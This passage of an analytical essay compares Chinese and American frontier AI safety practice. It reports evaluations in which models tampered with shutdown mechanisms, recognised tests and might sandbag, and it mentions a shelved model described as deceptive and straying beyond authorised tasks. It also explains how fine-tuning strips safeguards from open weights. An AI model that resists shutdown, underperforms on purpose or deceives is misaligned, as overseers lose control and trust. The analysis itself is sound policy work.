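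DeepSeek paid for Concordia's evaluation, at a price the two agreed in advance, but had no say in the findings. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek. The two evaluations used different models and tests, so the nearly identical percentages are partly a coincidence. Still, the similar results make it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a product of one team's methods or one model's training.

The fall from 39 to 2 percent suggests that the model had no strong tendency to keep itself running. Fangcun's researchers attributed its behavior to a tendency to prioritize finishing the task. If so, clearer instructions and training can do much to reduce the problem. But an operator in an emergency may not have written the right instruction beforehand, and even the lower rate means that some shutdowns would fail. A switch that the model has no permission to access would be safer.

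Both groups also warned that the models often appeared to recognise when they were being tested. Real use presumably resembles the tests that a model doesn't recognise, and the tampering rate in those could be very different from the published figure. Suppose Fangcun's model, which tampered in 39 percent of the shutdown tests overall, recognised half of them. Its rate in the other half could then be anywhere from zero to 78 percent. It would be zero if the model tampered only in the tests it recognised, perhaps treating them as a puzzle, and 78 percent if it never tampered in those.

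This problem weakens every yellow line that depends on behaviour. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, read the model's reasoning and check the logs, as Concordia did. They can also rely more on tests of ability, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. But this protection is incomplete too, since a model can deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. Shanghai AI Lab tests for sandbagging, but a model that was good at it would appear to be in the green zone.

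### Releasing the weights

Chinese companies have released many of their best models as open weights, so other people decide how to run them. Tse and colleagues give good reasons for releasing models this way. Outside researchers can inspect the model and check the developer's claims. Hospitals can keep patients' data on their own computers, and poorer countries can adapt a strong model to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can run the model during an attack without waiting for a foreign supplier's permission.

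An open release cannot be recalled, and it also lets users undo much of the safety training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. A small number of harmful examples can be enough, and an attacker can use the model itself to write them. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues also report that researchers broke leading "unlearning" methods, meant to remove dangerous knowledge, by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

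Fine-tuning a frontier model still takes expensive hardware and expertise, but a single capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done it themselves. A developer therefore has to plan for the most skilled person who might download the model, as well as for the typical user.

Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data the most durable defence, because users can't reactivate knowledge that the model never learned. But a user with the right scientific papers could still give them to the model and ask for an explanation. Developers also don't know precisely which texts produce which abilities, so they can't be sure of removing the right ones.

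Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to fine-tune them for harm before release and measure the worst they can do. Concordia's DeepSeek evaluation, published the same month, used only the company's public interface, without such fine-tuning. It found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. By the standard of Concordia's own guide, this result is a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the weights.

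GLM-5.3 was the first prominent test of staged release in China. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners got access first, then other users through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights last.

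The delay gave defenders a head start and Z.AI a chance to find serious problems while it could still act on them, but it was short, since many organisations take months to install security updates. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models best at exploiting flaws. Z.AI released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify a model for almost any purpose. This is in tension with the state's AI Safety Governance Framework, which calls on developers and open-source communities to specify prohibited uses.

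Moonshot faces the same difficulty with Kimi. It can block attacks on its own service, where it sees the requests and can close accounts, but people who download the weights can train the restrictions away.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with other tools. This avoids blaming one company for an ability that is freely available elsewhere, but it means the standard loosens as the field advances. Models well below the best closed ones would get only light checks, even though they can be more dangerous than anything that existed two years earlier. Small additions also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases adds 10 percent to the risk, the total grows to about 2.6 times its original level, although no single release looks alarming. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and ask developers to review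 the cumulative trend, but a single company has little reason to hold back a release because of the risk that nine others have added.

The guide also bases its thresholds on an overall judgement of the environment, the threats, the model's abilities and society's resilience. Resilience should count, because a model that designs viruses is less dangerous where every DNA supplier screens its orders. But developers aren't well placed to judge resilience, and the weights will reach countries with very different defences, so a strict floor would have to protect the least prepared of them.

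More surprisingly, Tse and colleagues do not count loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. Concordia's own shutdown figures are at least some evidence. Guardrails reduced tampering from 40 to 12 percent, and people who download a model can run it without them. Someone preparing for the worst case would also consider that nobody can switch off every copy of a downloaded model.

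### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed a set of AI safety commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. A July 2025 update extended the commitments to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues think may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five more companies also signed.

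These are mostly promises to test models. A company could find that its model gives effective advice on making nerve gas, release it anyway, and still have kept its promise to test it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025) compared eight developers against the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It listed a published safety framework for each of the five Western companies, but none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud.

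Some Chinese companies have since become more open. DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results. In 2026 it let Concordia publish an unflattering evaluation, and Z.AI helped write public rules for open-weight releases. Z.AI had an interest in those rules, which present its own handling of GLM-5.3 as an example to follow.

Zhang and colleagues argue that China should make such policies compulsory. Developers would announce which abilities they will test for, what result would trigger action and what they would then do. The proposal fits the first two phases of China's emergency system, prevention and early warning. They compare it to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. They also think regulators are capable of it, because China's standard for generative AI already sets numerical pass marks. But those pass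 marks are for content, and testers have much more practice judging whether an answer breaks a content rule than whether a model could escape.

### How American developers compare

The leading American companies have published more detailed policies, but outside reviewers do not rate them highly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Most of the companies were American and none was Chinese. Their total scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

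The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard that an older industry has had decades to meet. It is more telling that companies' frameworks generally did not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or say what level of capability would make them pause development. The European code asks for such limits to be clear and measurable. It also requires developers to define at least one tier of danger that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might reach it. This requirement is close to the Chinese maxim's advice to think through the disaster before it comes.

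Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached red lines. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". No company scored above C− for existential safety, which covers the danger that a very capable system escapes human control. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI. However, seven outside reviewers assigned the grades. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey.

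### Moving the line

A company can change its own threshold by editing a document, and sometimes it should, because early thresholds were guesses. If a test turns out to measure memorised facts instead of practical skill, keeping the old pass mark doesn't make anyone safer. But a company usually discovers the faults in a threshold when a profitable model is about to cross it, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have found the same faults if the model had stayed well below it.

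The order of events helps show whether a company changed a threshold to fit a test result. A company that announces a new threshold before testing its next model can't have fitted the threshold to the result. If it also reports the result against the old threshold, readers can see whether the change affected the decision. Yellow lines are more likely than red lines to be raised to fit a result, because each small increase seems harmless while the red line is still some way off.

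Developers can also manipulate the score instead of the threshold, as Chinese provinces seem to have done with their death counts. A company could train a model to refuse the questions in a well-known test while it still answers similar ones. Testers can make this harder by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often. Adaptive attacks like Concordia's also make it harder, because the attacker isn't limited to a fixed list.

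### When a rival keeps going

Some of the weakened pledges now depend on what competitors do. An example with invented numbers shows why a company might want that condition. Two companies each have a risky model. Releasing a model earns its owner 10 units but adds a 2 percent chance of a disaster in which each company would lose 300 units. Each company therefore loses an average of 6 units per release, whether the release is its own or its competitor's.

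A company that releases its model gains 10 units and loses 6, so it ends up 4 units better off than if it had held back, whatever its rival does. If both companies reason this way, each gains 10, loses 12 and ends up 2 units worse off than if neither had released. A promise to hold back if the other does can solve the problem only if each company can check on the other. Otherwise, either can claim that its rival has already released its model. The disaster would also harm millions of people who would not share in the gains, so even two companies that cooperated perfectly might accept more risk than the public would.

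Companies don't always give in to this pressure. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

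OpenAI gave up a finished product in a fierce market, which is better evidence of a working red line than any published framework. But it is one decision by one company, judged against standards the company wrote. OpenAI also continued its development work and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Companies have been abandoning their promises to pause development, and a long pause would be a much bigger sacrifice than holding back a release for a month or two.

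American states have begun to turn some of these promises into law. Zhang and colleagues report that since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour limit. In California, a company can no longer quietly ignore its framework, but it still chooses the thresholds. In the example of the two companies, a penalty of more than 4 units would make holding back the better choice for both, provided that someone else set the line and could tell when a company had crossed it.
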